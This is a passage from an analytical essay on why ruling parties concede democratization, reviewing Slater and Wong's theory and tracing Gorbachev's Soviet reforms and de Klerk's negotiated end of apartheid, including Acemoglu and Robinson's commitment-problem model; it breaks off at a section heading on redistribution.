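Gammon suspects that specialists on these countries will ask whether the regimes chose to liberalize or were forced to. Slater and Wong treat protest as one of the signals, so mass pressure does not contradict their theory. They care whether the rulers could have refused. Hanelt accepts that South Korea's rulers, who had crushed protests before, could have done so. Dunlop's recollections only partly support this. He believed that Chun was not losing control of the country, but also that martial law might have led to civil war because some soldiers might not have obeyed.

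The theory therefore depends heavily on what counts as strength. Another reviewer of *From Development to Democracy* (2023) complains that the meanings of weakness and strength seem to shift through the book. In that reviewer's reading, Singapore's ruling party, the PAP, is too strong to need to concede, while China's was too weak in 1989 and now has no signal that it should. If the theory can explain every outcome this way, it rules out very little. Croissant raises a similar doubt, asking how anyone knows that the PAP lacks confidence in Singapore's stability.

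Slater's definition of strength in the 2024 interview helps a little. It consists of well-organized conservative parties, capable bureaucracies and a good economic record, all of which a researcher can examine before a regime opens. But he does not say how much of each is enough, and the assessment of Malaysia seems to have changed with events. In *The Strength to Concede*, Slater and Wong (2013) still listed UMNO among the parties that were well placed to thrive if they conceded. By 2022, after UMNO's defeat, they classed Malaysia as "embittered", meaning that its rulers had missed their chance, though they had already written in 2012 that UMNO's best moment was 1998.

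A party's later success is poor evidence that it was confident when it conceded, because old ruling parties often recover whether or not they left willingly. Miller (2019), in *Don't Call It a Comeback*, studied 84 such parties and found that after 41 transitions since 1940 the old party survived and won power again. One of his examples is Bulgaria's Communists, who gave way as their whole bloc was collapsing. James Loxton, who studies these parties, tells Gultasli in *Democratic Backsliding Is Driven More by Populism than Authoritarian Successor Parties* that voters returned one to office in more than half of the democracies founded between the 1970s and 2010. To show that a party conceded because it expected to win, historians need evidence of what its leaders believed at the time. The book offers no new evidence of this because it contains no fresh interviews or archival research, as Gammon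 notes.

Slater and Wong also argue that foreign governments should offer conditional encouragement to autocrats who build effective institutions. Miller's results count against part of this advice, because he finds that new democracies tend to be of lower quality and less likely to survive when the old ruling party does well. Loxton sees benefits as well, because such parties give the old regime's supporters a voice, and he thinks they rarely destroy a democracy.

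The reviewers still think highly of *From Development to Democracy*. Hanelt thoroughly recommends it and finds Taiwan by far the clearest case. Croissant calls the book impressive, and Denney finds its framework compelling.

They leave largely unanswered the objection that a winning party can wait to democratize, and the record does not show that waiting is a mistake. Slater (2012), in *Strong-State Democratization in Malaysia and Singapore*, concedes that the strong states that would make democracy safe for these rulers also allow them to avoid it.

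| Ruling party | Decision | How long it then kept power |
|---|---|---|
| Kuomintang, Taiwan | Lifted martial law in 1987 | 13 years |
| DJP and its successors, South Korea | Conceded direct elections in 1987 | 10 years |
| Golkar, Indonesia | Opened the system in 1998 | Lost the presidency after 17 months, but stayed in government |
| UMNO, Malaysia | Refused in 1998 | 20 years |
| PAP, Singapore | Did not concede after its setback in 2011 | Still in power |

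UMNO might have ruled longer, or lost less badly, if it had conceded in 1998, but nobody can test this. The consequences of waiting also fell on people other than Mahathir, who had chosen to wait. He retired in 2003, later broke with UMNO, and led the coalition that defeated it in 2018, becoming prime minister again at 92.

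## The Soviet Union: Gorbachev's reforms and the loss of party control

The Communist Party of the Soviet Union had governed since 1917, and its elections gave voters one approved candidate for each seat. It therefore had no idea how many votes it could count on, unlike the ruling parties of Taiwan and Malaysia, which had some idea after fighting elections for decades. When Mikhail Gorbachev allowed contested elections in March 1989, party leaders learned within two days how many of their officials the voters disliked. The party gave up its constitutional monopoly on power a year later, and the Soviet Union had dissolved by the end of 1991.

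### What the Politburo expected in 1985

The country had ministries, a parliament called the Supreme Soviet and fifteen republics with their own governments, but the party told all of them what to do. Its 15 million members had cells in every ministry, military unit and university, according to American Affairs' *Lessons of the Fall*. Full-time officials, known as the apparatus, passed orders from the Secretariat in Moscow down to regional and district committees. A Central Committee of about 300 senior figures met in plenums and formally elected the Politburo, the small group that made the main decisions, and the general secretary who led it. Members could not openly oppose a decision once the leaders had made it. The Oxford political scientist Archie Brown regards this discipline and the party's monopoly of power as the system's two main pillars in *Mikhail Gorbachev* (Brown 2021).

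Konstantin Chernenko died on 10 March 1985, the third general secretary to die in less than two and a half years. Half of the ten remaining Politburo members were in their seventies (NZPA-AP, *Half of Politburo over 70*). Gorbachev was 54 and had often chaired meetings while Chernenko was ill. Krechetnikov (2005) writes that a backroom deal with Andrei Gromyko, the veteran foreign minister, helped him succeed Chernenko.

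Gromyko proposed Gorbachev as general secretary the day after Chernenko died, and every speaker agreed, according to the transcript in the National Security Archive's *Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU* (1985). They praised his energy, his grasp of economics and his way with people. Gromyko admitted that many of those present found it hard to look far into the future, and he warned them not to let the world see a split. Nobody mentioned political reform. Gorbachev promised to pick up the pace but told them, "We should not change our policy."

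Brown (2010), in *Gorbachev and Perestroika*, calls it a myth that the Politburo chose Gorbachev because he was a reformer. Heydar Aliyev, who took part in the meeting that chose him, said later that none of them had known he would be one. They might have guessed from a speech he gave in December 1984, but his views were then much less radical than they became by 1988. Like Suárez, Gorbachev proved to be a covert democrat, but he did not yet know how far he would go, whereas Suárez had a reform law ready within months.

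### From openness to contested elections

Gorbachev's programme of perestroika, or restructuring, began as an attempt to make the existing economy work better, but by 1988 it had come to mean rebuilding the political system from its foundations. Glasnost, or openness, meant letting the press and the public discuss what censors had hidden. Gorbachev wanted to expose officials who were obstructing him, and glasnost was useful for this.

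The Chernobyl disaster gave Gorbachev a strong argument for openness. After a reactor at the nuclear plant in Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986, the government said nothing in public until Swedish monitors had detected the radiation two days later. By the end of the year, reform-minded editors were running the weeklies *Ogonyok* and *Moscow News*, and the physicist Andrei Sakharov, the best-known dissident, had returned from internal exile. The historian Vladislav Zubok doubts that the disaster did the system much direct harm. In Cowell's interview *The Collapse of the USSR*, he says that containing the damage cost up to 12 billion roubles, a little over 1 per cent of national income.

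At the Central Committee plenum of January 1987, Gorbachev proposed secret ballots with more than one candidate, including for party secretaries. The committee gave this only vague approval, but he had put political reform on the agenda. Brown dates the serious struggle inside the party from this meeting. In October the Politburo argued over a draft speech in which Gorbachev wrote of "socialist pluralism". Aliyev called pluralism an alien concept. Anatoly Lukyanov, a Central Committee secretary, said Communists would not share power with anyone.

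The hardliners' first public challenge came in March 1988, when the newspaper *Sovetskaya Rossiya* printed a letter in which Nina Andreyeva, a Leningrad teacher, defended Stalin's record. Yegor Ligachev, the second most powerful man in the party, used the Secretariat to promote it. Gorbachev had the Politburo discuss the letter and approve a rebuttal in *Pravda*, the party's main newspaper, and then made his plans more radical.

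Gorbachev presented them to the Nineteenth Party Conference, which opened on 28 June. In his report, printed in *19th All-Union Conference of the CPSU*, he called reform of the political system the crucial question. He admitted that the leaders had underestimated how serious the stagnation was, and that the budget deficit was causing inflation. Delegates, many of them party officials, voted for contested elections to a new legislature with real powers. Brown sees this as the point when Gorbachev moved from liberalizing the system to democratizing it. The step was limited because the Communist Party would still be the only legal party, so voters could defeat its officials but not remove it from government.

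The delegates would have found it hard to refuse. For two years the press had reported how officials blocked economic reform, and the party had publicly agreed that they were a problem. Once it had also announced an election date, cancelling the vote would have amounted to admitting publicly that it feared the voters.

In the autumn Gorbachev weakened the apparatus that might have managed those elections. The Central Committee and the Supreme Soviet met at short notice on successive days. According to *The New York Review of Books*, he ousted some opponents, made himself head of state and effectively abolished the Secretariat. He also closed nearly all the Central Committee's economic departments. The CIA's *Gorbachev's Reorganization of the Party* (1989) describes these changes in its subtitle as "breaking the stranglehold of the apparatus". Regional secretaries who had always taken instructions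 from Moscow now had to win votes on their own.

### The election of March 1989

Voters filled 1,500 of the 2,250 seats in the new Congress of People's Deputies, and official organizations filled the other 750. The party had 100 of these reserved seats and put forward exactly 100 candidates, including Gorbachev, so he did not have to win a public vote. Leaders of other organizations could not always control who filled their reserved seats. The Academy of Sciences left Sakharov off its list until its researchers protested, and then elected him in April.

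In the ordinary districts, candidates could stand without the party's approval and campaign on their own platforms (Savranskaya, 2019). Many districts still had only one name on the ballot. But voters crossed out the candidates they did not want, and even an unopposed candidate needed more than half the votes to win. Yuri Solovyov, the party chief in Leningrad and a junior member of the Politburo, stood unopposed and lost, with about 110,000 people voting for him and 130,000 crossing out his name.

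All seven of Leningrad's party, government and military leaders lost. In Moscow, Boris Yeltsin, whom Gorbachev had dropped from the leadership after Yeltsin complained about the slow pace of reform, won 89 per cent of the vote against the authorities' candidate. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that three days after the election *Pravda* had still not printed the Leningrad results.

Savranskaya writes that some 20 per cent of party candidates lost. This is probably the figure that Lukyanov gave the Politburo for party secretaries. The great majority of the winners also belonged to the party, so the figure does not mean that a fifth of all Communist candidates lost to non-Communists. When voters could choose between ordinary Communists and the officials who ran their region, many voted against the officials.

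The Politburo discussed the result on 28 March, two days after the vote. Gorbachev opened by calling it a major step forward and said that all future elections would be like this one. He blamed the losses mainly on the economy, which he thought was in a more critical state than in 1985. The notes in the National Security Archive's *Transcript of CC CPSU Politburo Session* (1989) show that his colleagues disagreed about what had gone wrong.

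| Speaker | Main explanation | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|
| Nikolai Ryzhkov, prime minister | Complacency after two good years; shortages | Take concrete measures and call the press to order |
| Yegor Ligachev | Press attacks on the party and its history | Put certain newspapers under the Central Committee |
| Yuri Solovyov | An organized opposition that the party had underestimated | Work hard to avoid losing the regional elections too |
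| Viktor Chebrikov, former KGB chief | Baltic activists campaigning across the country | Keep the losers in their jobs; give leaders more television time |
| Vadim Medvedev, in charge of ideology | Rules that set party members against each other; real public discontent | Publish a frank analysis |
| Eduard Shevardnadze, foreign minister | Past mistakes, and shortages of sugar and detergent | Break openly with the past |

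Ligachev reminded the others that the crises in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968 had begun with the press, but he said repression was unnecessary. Nobody suggested annulling the vote. Medvedev admitted the party had tolerated campaign practices it disliked because interfering might have "trampled the first shoots of democracy". When he pointed out that Western parties controlled their lists of candidates, Gorbachev replied that doing so in a one-party system would mean clamping down even tighter.

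Some of the figures should have worried anyone hoping to reverse course, because people whom the party would need to enforce its orders had voted for Yeltsin, its most prominent critic. Lukyanov reported that 80 per cent of voters at the KGB's graduate school had chosen Yeltsin. Lev Zaikov, the Moscow party chief, said that Yeltsin had won 89 per cent in a settlement inhabited only by generals. Gorbachev ended the meeting by declaring a major political victory and telling his colleagues that defeat was "out of the question". Three of his allies, including Medvedev, took notes of the meeting, so the notes may understate how angry the others were.

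### From the Congress to the end of the state

The Congress opened on 25 May, and millions watched live broadcasts in which Sakharov and other deputies criticized the leadership. Two months earlier, Shevardnadze had told the Politburo that the election proved democracy was possible under one party. That claim became hard to defend once Communist deputies voted against each other in public. Party discipline had required members to defend a common line, and voters had rewarded those who ignored it. The Nation's *The End of the Story?*, a review of one of Brown's books, dates the end of communism in Russia to December 1989, when the leadership could no longer impose a single line on the party or relay orders through it.

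By then the Communist parties of Eastern Europe were falling, and opposition deputies in Moscow were demanding the repeal of Article 6 of the constitution, which guaranteed the party's "leading role". Gorbachev won the Central Committee's agreement to the repeal in February 1990. Yeltsin cast the only vote against Gorbachev's platform, which he thought too timid. In March the Congress repealed the guarantee and elected Gorbachev to a new, stronger presidency.

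The republics held their own contested elections that year. Lithuania's new parliament declared independence in March, before the repeal took effect. In May the Russian parliament chose Yeltsin as its chairman, and in June it declared Russia sovereign by 907 votes to 13. In *Collapse from Inside-Out or Outside-In?*, Beissinger (2023) considers this probably the most important tipping point in the collapse. The Soviet government now faced rival governments with stronger electoral mandates, because voters had never elected Gorbachev directly. In June 1991 Russians elected Yeltsin president by popular vote.

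Gorbachev negotiated a new treaty with the republics that were willing to stay in a looser union. On 18 August 1991, shortly before it was due to be signed, the KGB chief Vladimir Kryuchkov and other senior officials confined him to his holiday house in Crimea, then announced that his vice-president had taken over. Tanks entered Moscow, but the plotters failed to arrest Yeltsin, who called for resistance from the Russian parliament building. They gave up after three days. Yeltsin suspended the party in Russia and later banned it. Ukrainians voted for independence on 1 December, and a week later the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus agreed to dissolve the union. Gorbachev resigned on 25 December.

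### Why the party did not remove Gorbachev

The Soviet Communist Party had removed a leader before, when it ousted Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. Gorbachev's critics in the Central Committee could probably have assembled a majority to remove him at some point before 1990.

The party's habits protected Gorbachev. Geddes describes an incentive for party factions to stay together. In the Soviet Union this incentive favoured reform, because the reformer led the party and opposing him openly meant splitting it. Speaker after speaker had praised unity when the Politburo chose him as general secretary. The post also carried authority over doctrine. Brown points out that only the general secretary could have made a forbidden word like "pluralism" respectable.

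His opponents also had trouble telling when to act. Gorbachev put each reform in Leninist language and gave way on details when he met resistance. When Chebrikov objected in October 1987 to the statement that the country had built an authoritarian-bureaucratic "model" of socialism, Gorbachev offered to change "model" to "methods". The reviewer in Times Higher Education's *Russia's redundant revolutionary* doubts that such subterfuge served a general strategy, and thinks Gorbachev and, to a lesser extent, Brown imposed one with hindsight. If so, the lack of a strategy may have protected him even better than a secret plan, since his colleagues had nothing to discover.

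Meanwhile, Gorbachev was changing the people and institutions that could have moved against him. He told the Politburo in March 1989 that the party had replaced two-thirds of its regional leaders since he took office. The 1988 reorganization had taken away Ligachev's control of the Secretariat, which he might have used to coordinate resistance. The defeated officials complained angrily at a plenum on 25 April 1989, where Solovyov called for a separate congress of workers' deputies, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Gorbachev Ousts Leningrad's Recalcitrant Party Boss*. But at the same meeting 74 members of the Central Committee, about a quarter of the total, retired at Gorbachev's urging, and in July he removed Solovyov.

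After Gorbachev became president in March 1990, the Central Committee's wishes mattered less because it could remove him as general secretary but not as president. The National Interest's *How the Soviet Union Thought Itself to Death* recounts his opponents' attempt to take the party post from him in April 1991. Gorbachev offered to resign as general secretary, and the committee backed down. The men who tried to overthrow him that August held state offices, and most owed those offices to him.

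By then the plotters had to defeat Yeltsin and several republics as well as remove Gorbachev, which would have required killing people on a scale that few of them were ready for. American Affairs reports that all but five of the 500 KGB agents Kryuchkov ordered into action against Gorbachev obeyed. But Beissinger thinks the wider elite was unwilling to use the necessary violence, and describes its members as Brezhnev-era bureaucrats rather than Stalinists. Gorbachev's own reluctance to use force had already allowed the republican movements to grow. Some officials also had less reason to fight because they were turning state property into private wealth.

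### The dispute over causes

Historians who disagree about the collapse are often explaining different events. Brown (2017), in *The Soviet Union*, separates the end of the communist system, which he places in 1989–90, from the end of the Soviet state in 1991. Gorbachev intended much of the dismantling of the communist system but tried to preserve the Soviet state.

Brown begins his explanation of the reforms with Gorbachev's own choices, arguing from transcripts, memoirs and interviews that no other member of the 1985 Politburo would have chosen democratization. The economy was stagnating, but Gorbachev put political reform ahead of economic reform, which is hard to explain if economic need was driving him. Brown adds that reform also depended on the general secretary having enough power to impose unwelcome change, and on a minority in the party's research institutes and international departments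 who wanted reform, including future advisers such as Alexander Yakovlev and Anatoly Chernyaev. Many of this minority had been to the West.

Zubok (2021) is much harder on Gorbachev, arguing in *Collapse* that misguided reforms deprived the government of resources and strengthened separatism. The anti-alcohol campaign cut tax revenue. A 1987 law gave state enterprises more freedom while most prices stayed fixed, and managers learned to buy goods at the state price and resell them at the market price. The government covered its growing deficit with new roubles, and goods disappeared from the shops. Zubok told Cowell that losing control of the currency did more damage than the Baltic and Caucasian revolts, the Cold War or Chernobyl. According to bne IntelliNews, he also blames the dismantling of the party apparatus, which he calls a "historic miscalculation".

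The Princeton historian Stephen Kotkin argues in *Armageddon Averted* (2001) that the Soviet elite brought down its own system. He portrays Gorbachev as a believing Communist who wanted a humane socialism and unintentionally destroyed the institutions holding the country together. In his account, officials then looted what they were supposed to manage. Schwarz (2002), in a review also titled *Armageddon Averted*, values Kotkin's reminder that the leaders had an immense army and security service and could have held on to power, whatever the consequences. Anderson (2002), in *Decline and Fall*, accepts much of the account but thinks Kotkin overrates idealism and underrates the elite's interest in its own survival.

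Beissinger gives nationalism a larger role. He studied the protests of the period and argues that glasnost changed what people thought possible. In 1987 the idea of Russian sovereignty was unimaginable, but by mid-1990 politicians of every kind accepted it. Successful movements in one republic encouraged movements in others. He counters Zubok with research on 69 countries, almost all of which had suffered runaway inflation at some time since 1900. Fewer than 7 per cent of such financial crises led to a coup attempt or mass revolt, let alone the break-up of a country.

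The timing supports Beissinger on the Baltic republics. In March 1989, before the worst of the rouble's troubles, Boris Pugo, a former party leader in Latvia, told the Politburo that the popular fronts there had achieved everything they wanted. In Russia, the evidence fits Zubok better. The Politburo heard constantly about shortages, and Yeltsin turned discontent over them against Gorbachev and then against the union. Beissinger's comparison with other financial crises also weakens Zubok's argument less than it seems to, since few of those countries were dismantling their ruling institutions at the same time.

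Brown's account best explains why the party allowed the 1989 election, which neither economic failure nor nationalism explains. Lukyanov told the Politburo of more than 1,200 demonstrations in nine months, with 13 million participants, but most of them came after the party conference had approved the vote. Hahn (2015), in *Perestroika's Demise*, likewise describes a revolution led from above by one elite faction against another. That description fits the beginning of the process better than its last two years, when voters and crowds in the republics increasingly limited what any faction in Moscow could do.

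### Could the system have lasted without reform?

Kotkin calls the Soviet Union of 1985 "lethargically stable", and Brown agrees that it faced neither an economic nor a political crisis. Officially, the economy grew by 2.7 per cent in 1984, although the CIA put growth closer to zero. The dissident movement was weaker than it had been ten or twenty years before. Brown thinks an unreformed economy and political system can survive together for decades, and gives North Korea as an example. Crowley (2010) reports in *Book Review* that Kotkin similarly believed the elite could have kept the Soviet system going for decades.

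In Jack's *Collapse*, Zubok says leaders could have saved the Soviet Union by introducing markets without democratization. Beissinger finds little evidence for this. Freeing prices would have brought inflation and unemployment no matter who ordered it, and the Soviet Union lacked China's large rural population. Brown notes that a few new appointments were enough to change foreign policy, but economic reform depended on a huge number of ministry officials, factory managers and regional party secretaries, who could hold it up through resistance or inertia. The historian Stephen Cohen thought democratic reform itself could have succeeded. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *The Soviet Might-Have-Been*, he believed most of the union might still exist if Gorbachev had sent Yeltsin away as an ambassador in the 1980s.

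The argument that the Soviet Union could not have survived for long is financial. Oil earned most of the country's hard currency, and its price collapsed in the winter of 1985–86, less than a year after Gorbachev took office. Any successor to Chernenko would have had to cut imports, investment or military spending. Jacobin's *The Soviet Crisis Was Predictable. Its Outcome Was Not* (2026), a review of recent histories, takes a middle position, as its title indicates.

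A harsher leader would still have had censorship, a disciplined party and a feared KGB when that crisis came. Poland's Communists had faced worse in 1981, with a mass opposition movement and a bankrupt economy, and martial law kept them in power for most of the decade. The Soviet party could therefore probably have ruled through the 1990s without political reform. Forecasts beyond that depend on oil prices and on what leaders who never took office would have done.

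## South Africa: de Klerk negotiates the end of white rule

South Africa's National Party (NP) knew how to fight elections, unlike Gorbachev's Communists. It had won every general election since 1948, but the black majority had no vote. Under apartheid, the NP's system of racial separation, people's official racial classification determined where they could live and work. Whites, who made up about 13 per cent of the population by 1990, had rival parties and an opposition press. F. W. de Klerk therefore governed most South Africans as a dictator, though white voters could remove him. He could not expect to thrive under universal suffrage as the Kuomintang did, because his party had oppressed most of the new voters.

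### Reform and emergency under Botha

In 1976 a protest by schoolchildren in Soweto, a black township outside Johannesburg, grew into an uprising in which 575 people died. *Paths of Political Development* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) treats the uprising as a turning point. The government legalized African trade unions, and under P. W. Botha, who took office in 1978, it opened more skilled jobs to Africans. A new constitution in 1984 gave separate chambers of parliament to Indians and to Coloureds, the South African term for people of mixed ancestry, but whites kept a secure majority. Africans got no chamber because the government expected them to vote in "homelands", poor rural territories that it was declaring independent.

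Botha's concessions strengthened his opponents, which fits Treisman's idea of a slippery slope. The newly legal unions led many of the protests that followed. In 1985 political violence killed 879 people, and 240,000 workers took part in 390 strikes. Botha declared a national state of emergency in June 1986 and sent the army into the townships. By 1988 soldiers, police and mass detention had contained the revolt, though strikes and boycotts continued.

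After Botha had a stroke in January 1989, the NP's members of parliament elected de Klerk party leader by 69 votes to 61 over the finance minister, Barend du Plessis. De Klerk led the party in the Transvaal, where it was losing voters to the hardline Conservative Party, and he had a reputation for defending segregation. He became president after Botha resigned in August. In the September election the NP fell to 48 per cent of the white vote, while the Conservatives gained on its right and the liberal Democratic Party gained on its left. A week later de Klerk allowed about 30,000 people to march through Cape Town against apartheid, and in October he freed several of Nelson Mandela's fellow prisoners. Like Suárez, he was a covert democrat, although he did not yet intend to accept simple majority rule.

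### The speech of 2 February 1990

At the opening of parliament, de Klerk lifted the ban on the African National Congress (ANC), the main liberation movement, and on the smaller Pan Africanist Congress and the South African Communist Party. In his speech, *Address by the State President, Mr FW de Klerk* (1990), he also promised to free people jailed only for belonging to these organizations. He lifted restrictions on 33 other groups, ended emergency censorship of most news and suspended executions. He also announced that Mandela would be released without conditions, and Mandela walked out of prison nine days later, after 27 years.

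In his 1990 speech, de Klerk kept the state of emergency but limited detention under it to six months and said he would end it when conditions allowed. The main apartheid laws also remained, though he promised to repeal the one on segregated public facilities. The Conversation's *FW de Klerk made a speech 30 years ago that ended apartheid* (2020) incorrectly lists the end of the state of emergency among the speech's announcements.

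On the eve of the speech, British officials drafted a response assuming that any new moves would be "modest compared with media expectations", according to a letter in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *South Africa*. Many people expected Mandela's release, but few expected de Klerk to legalize the Communists on the same day. He did everything at once for a tactical reason, because the ANC was allied with the Communist Party and could have refused to negotiate while its ally remained illegal. De Klerk told parliament that his decisions presented everyone with a fait accompli, and that nobody had a reasonable excuse for further violence.

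He also summarized advice from officials, including some from the security services, who judged that events in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe had weakened organizations that once had strong support there. The ANC now seemed to prefer peaceful solutions, and the police believed they could control violence without banning anyone. The Berlin Wall had fallen less than three months earlier. NP leaders had long described the ANC as an instrument of Moscow that would introduce a Soviet-style economy, and de Klerk now called 1989 "the year in which Stalinist Communism expired". He concluded that the ANC had become less dangerous both as an armed enemy and as a possible government.

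### Which pressures mattered

Botha had faced most of the same pressures and had not legalized the ANC. They varied in how much they had changed by 1990.

| Pressure | What had happened by 1990 | How well it explains the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Unrest | It peaked in 1985–86, and the emergency then contained it | Made a return to the old order unlikely, but was not at its height |
| Debt | Foreign banks stopped renewing loans in 1985, and the government suspended repayment of about $14 billion | Strong, because growth required new foreign capital |
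| Sanctions | The US Congress imposed them in October 1986 over President Reagan's veto | Moderate on their own, stronger when combined with the debt |
| Demography | Whites had fallen from about a fifth of the population around 1950 to 13 per cent | Explains the direction of change, not its date |
| War | A 1988 agreement provided for Cuban troops to leave Angola and for Namibia's independence | Removed a threat on the border and cost the ANC its Angolan bases |

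De Klerk's speech contains evidence of the financial pressure. He aimed to keep running current account surpluses, which the country needed to repay foreign creditors, and to rebuild its currency reserves. He also asked foreign governments to reconsider their position towards South Africa. Acemoglu and Robinson report that capital had been leaving since the late 1970s and that strikes were badly damaging profits. Leading businessmen met the ANC abroad, and Afrikaner intellectuals held secret talks with it there.

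The ANC's guerrillas had never come close to defeating the army, but the army could not make black South Africans accept the government. The British political scientist James Hamill separates the internal causes of de Klerk's speech from external ones, such as sanctions and the upheaval in Eastern Europe. Financial pressure and unrest probably gave any NP leader reason to seek a settlement. The collapse of communism and the change of president better explain why the opening came in February 1990. According to a historian whom Acemoglu and Robinson quote, de Klerk thought his people's best hope was to negotiate while his government was still the dominant force.

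### From the referendum to a temporary coalition

De Klerk accepted universal suffrage in the 1990 speech, but his stated aims also included "no domination" and protection for minorities. He wanted everyone to vote without letting the majority govern alone. Formal talks opened in December 1991 at the Convention for a Democratic South Africa (Codesa). The NP proposed a confederation of states with extensive powers that the central government could not take away. Every party with a substantial number of seats would join the government, its leaders would take turns as chairman, and decisions would require consensus or a special majority.

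In February 1992 the NP lost a by-election in Potchefstroom, previously a safe seat, to the Conservatives. De Klerk responded with a referendum asking white voters whether the negotiations should continue. On 17 March, 68.7 per cent voted yes, on a turnout of 85 per cent. The Conservatives could no longer claim to speak for most whites, and officers and officials had less reason to doubt de Klerk's authority. The result did not show that whites accepted majority rule, since the question did not mention it and de Klerk had campaigned for power-sharing.

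De Klerk took a firm line in the talks after this victory. The talks stalled in May over the majority needed to pass a final constitution. The NP wanted three-quarters, while the ANC would go no higher than 70 per cent for most clauses. On 17 June supporters of the Zulu nationalist Inkatha movement killed about 45 people in the township of Boipatong. The ANC accused the police of complicity, broke off the talks and organized strikes and marches. In September soldiers of the Ciskei homeland fired on an ANC march at Bisho and killed 28 people.

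The violence frightened the leaders on both sides. On 26 September Mandela and de Klerk agreed that an elected assembly would write the final constitution. To settle the dispute over power-sharing, the Communist leader Joe Slovo then proposed "sunset clauses" that would guarantee a coalition for a fixed period and protect the jobs of white civil servants. By February 1993 the two sides had agreed on a coalition lasting up to five years and a timetable for elections. The NP had first sought a permanent veto, but in November, in the last hours of bargaining, de Klerk gave up even his demand for special majorities in the cabinet and accepted temporary seats in a government his party could not control.

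| Issue | What the NP sought | What it obtained in 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Permanent coalition of the larger parties, with a rotating chairman | Cabinet seats until 1999 for any party with at least 20 of the 400 seats in the National Assembly |
| Cabinet decisions | Consensus or special majorities | An effort to reach consensus, but no veto |
| Regions | States with extensive, irremovable powers | Nine provinces with much weaker powers |
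| Minorities | Rights for groups as well as individuals | Individual rights, with protection for language and culture |
| Final constitution | A three-quarters majority | A two-thirds majority, bound by 34 agreed principles that a constitutional court would enforce |
| Property | A private-enterprise economy | A right to property, with compensation for expropriation |

Some hardliners still threatened to fight. Inkatha, the Conservatives and other opponents of the settlement had formed the Freedom Alliance. In his February 1994 *Speech to fifth session of the Ninth Parliament*, De Klerk offered provinces wider taxing powers and their own constitutions, and left open further talks on an Afrikaner homeland. He suspected that the Alliance objected less to the text than to the country's political reality, which parliament could not change. Constand Viljoen, a former head of the armed forces with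 a large following among armed Afrikaners, decided to contest the election, and Inkatha entered the race a week before voting began.

In the founding election of 26–29 April 1994, the ANC won 62.7 per cent of the vote and 252 seats, too few to write the final constitution alone. The NP won 20.4 per cent and 82 seats, two more than it needed to name a deputy president. Mandela became president, and de Klerk became one of his two deputies. De Klerk withdrew the NP from the government in 1996, after the final constitution had dropped compulsory power-sharing. The NP, under a new name, won less than 2 per cent of the vote in 2004 and dissolved soon afterwards.

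### The amnesty and what the inquiries have heard

The interim constitution promised an amnesty for politically motivated crimes, an important exit guarantee because the police and army still controlled most of the country's weapons. In 1995 the new parliament made the amnesty conditional on full disclosure to a Truth and Reconciliation Commission. The commission later referred about 300 cases to prosecutors, but few reached court. If the negotiators secretly agreed that there would be no prosecutions, de Klerk's side obtained more than the written settlement gave it.

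The Khampepe Commission, a judicial inquiry into why prosecutors did not pursue these cases, has heard conflicting evidence on this. Lukhanyo Calata's father was one of the Cradock Four, activists whom security police murdered in 1985. Calata testified that in 2017 a deputy justice minister, John Jeffery, described the missing prosecutions as part of the settlement at Codesa. Jeffery disputes this, according to allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026). A remark made 25 years after the talks would be weak evidence of what the negotiators agreed, even if nobody disputed it. Thamm's *'Bodyguard of lies'* (2026) reports that former president Thabo Mbeki has denied holding secret discussions with apartheid-era generals and de Klerk, and that he blames the prosecuting authority.

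Other testimony suggests that many perpetrators escaped without needing such a deal. The commission heard that the security services had withheld a longer list of activists to be killed and the names of those who authorized murders, according to Thamm (2026), in *Apartheid security apparatus withheld wider ‘hit list’ of activists, inquiry hears*. If so, officers withheld the information they were supposed to exchange for amnesty, and most avoided trial anyway. Neither the commission nor a separate inquest into the Cradock murders has established that a secret bargain existed. The commission's report is due on 18 December 2026, according to Diarra (2026), in *Khampepe Commission Tests South Africa's Rule of Law*. The inquest was still hearing witnesses at the end of November, as eNCA's *Cradock Four inquest resumes, key apartheid figures to face testimony* (2026) reports.

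### Why a threatened elite might grant votes

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson use South Africa as one of their main examples in a general theory of democratization. *Our Argument* (Acemoglu and Robinson 2006) divides a society into an elite and a larger group of citizens who would gain from redistribution. Under a dictatorship the law gives power to the elite, but citizens occasionally gain another kind of power when a crisis lets them organize and threaten a revolution. The elite could offer them higher wages or more public spending, but the threat may soon pass, leaving the elite no reason to keep paying. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), which awarded the two men a share of that year's economics prize, calls this a commitment problem.

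A simplified two-period example shows the reasoning. Suppose a revolution would be worth 150 to the citizens, after subtracting the damage it causes, and the elite can transfer at most 100 in each period. The elite promises 100 today and 100 tomorrow, but the citizens expect it to keep the second promise only if they can threaten revolution again tomorrow, which has a one in four chance. The offer is therefore worth 100 + (0.25 × 100) = 125, and they would do better to revolt. A democracy that redistributed only 80 in each period would be worth 160, because citizens would still have their votes tomorrow. If the threat of revolution were permanent, the elite's original promise would be worth 200 and the citizens would not need democracy to enforce it.

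The elite can also use force. In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, it democratizes when citizens do not believe its promises and repression would harm it more than democracy would. Guarantees such as property rights make repression less attractive because the elite would lose less under democracy. Inequality gives citizens more reason to revolt, but it also gives the elite more to lose. Acemoglu and Robinson therefore expect democratization to be most likely at middling levels of inequality, and very unequal regimes to rely on repression.

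### How well the theory fits South Africa

Events after Soweto fit the commitment problem closely. The government announced it would stop creating homelands, then created two more once the unrest died down. Black leaders had good reason to distrust further promises from a parliament they did not elect. The theory also fits the bargaining of 1992–93, when mass protest and the risk of wider violence came shortly before the NP gave up its veto.

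The theory that fear of revolution causes democratization fits February 1990 less well. De Klerk legalized the ANC after the emergency had contained the revolt, and his advisers told him that the movement had become less threatening. The theory would predict the concession in 1985 or 1986, when Botha chose force. Its proponents could reply that de Klerk expected the unrest to return, or that democracy became more acceptable to the elite once the Soviet collapse reduced the risk of radical redistribution. Both replies are plausible, and the second is consistent with de Klerk's speech. But they shift the explanation from the strength of the threat to the elite's beliefs about the future, which are much harder to measure.

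The prediction about inequality is also hard to test with this case. South Africa was among the most unequal countries in the world, which fits its decades of repression but makes its democratization more surprising. Acemoglu and Robinson can explain the change by arguing that repression became harder to sustain. They also expect factory owners to resist democracy less than landowners do, because unrest disrupts industry more and land is easier to tax. The business leaders who sought out the ANC fit this expectation.

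### How much redistribution followed

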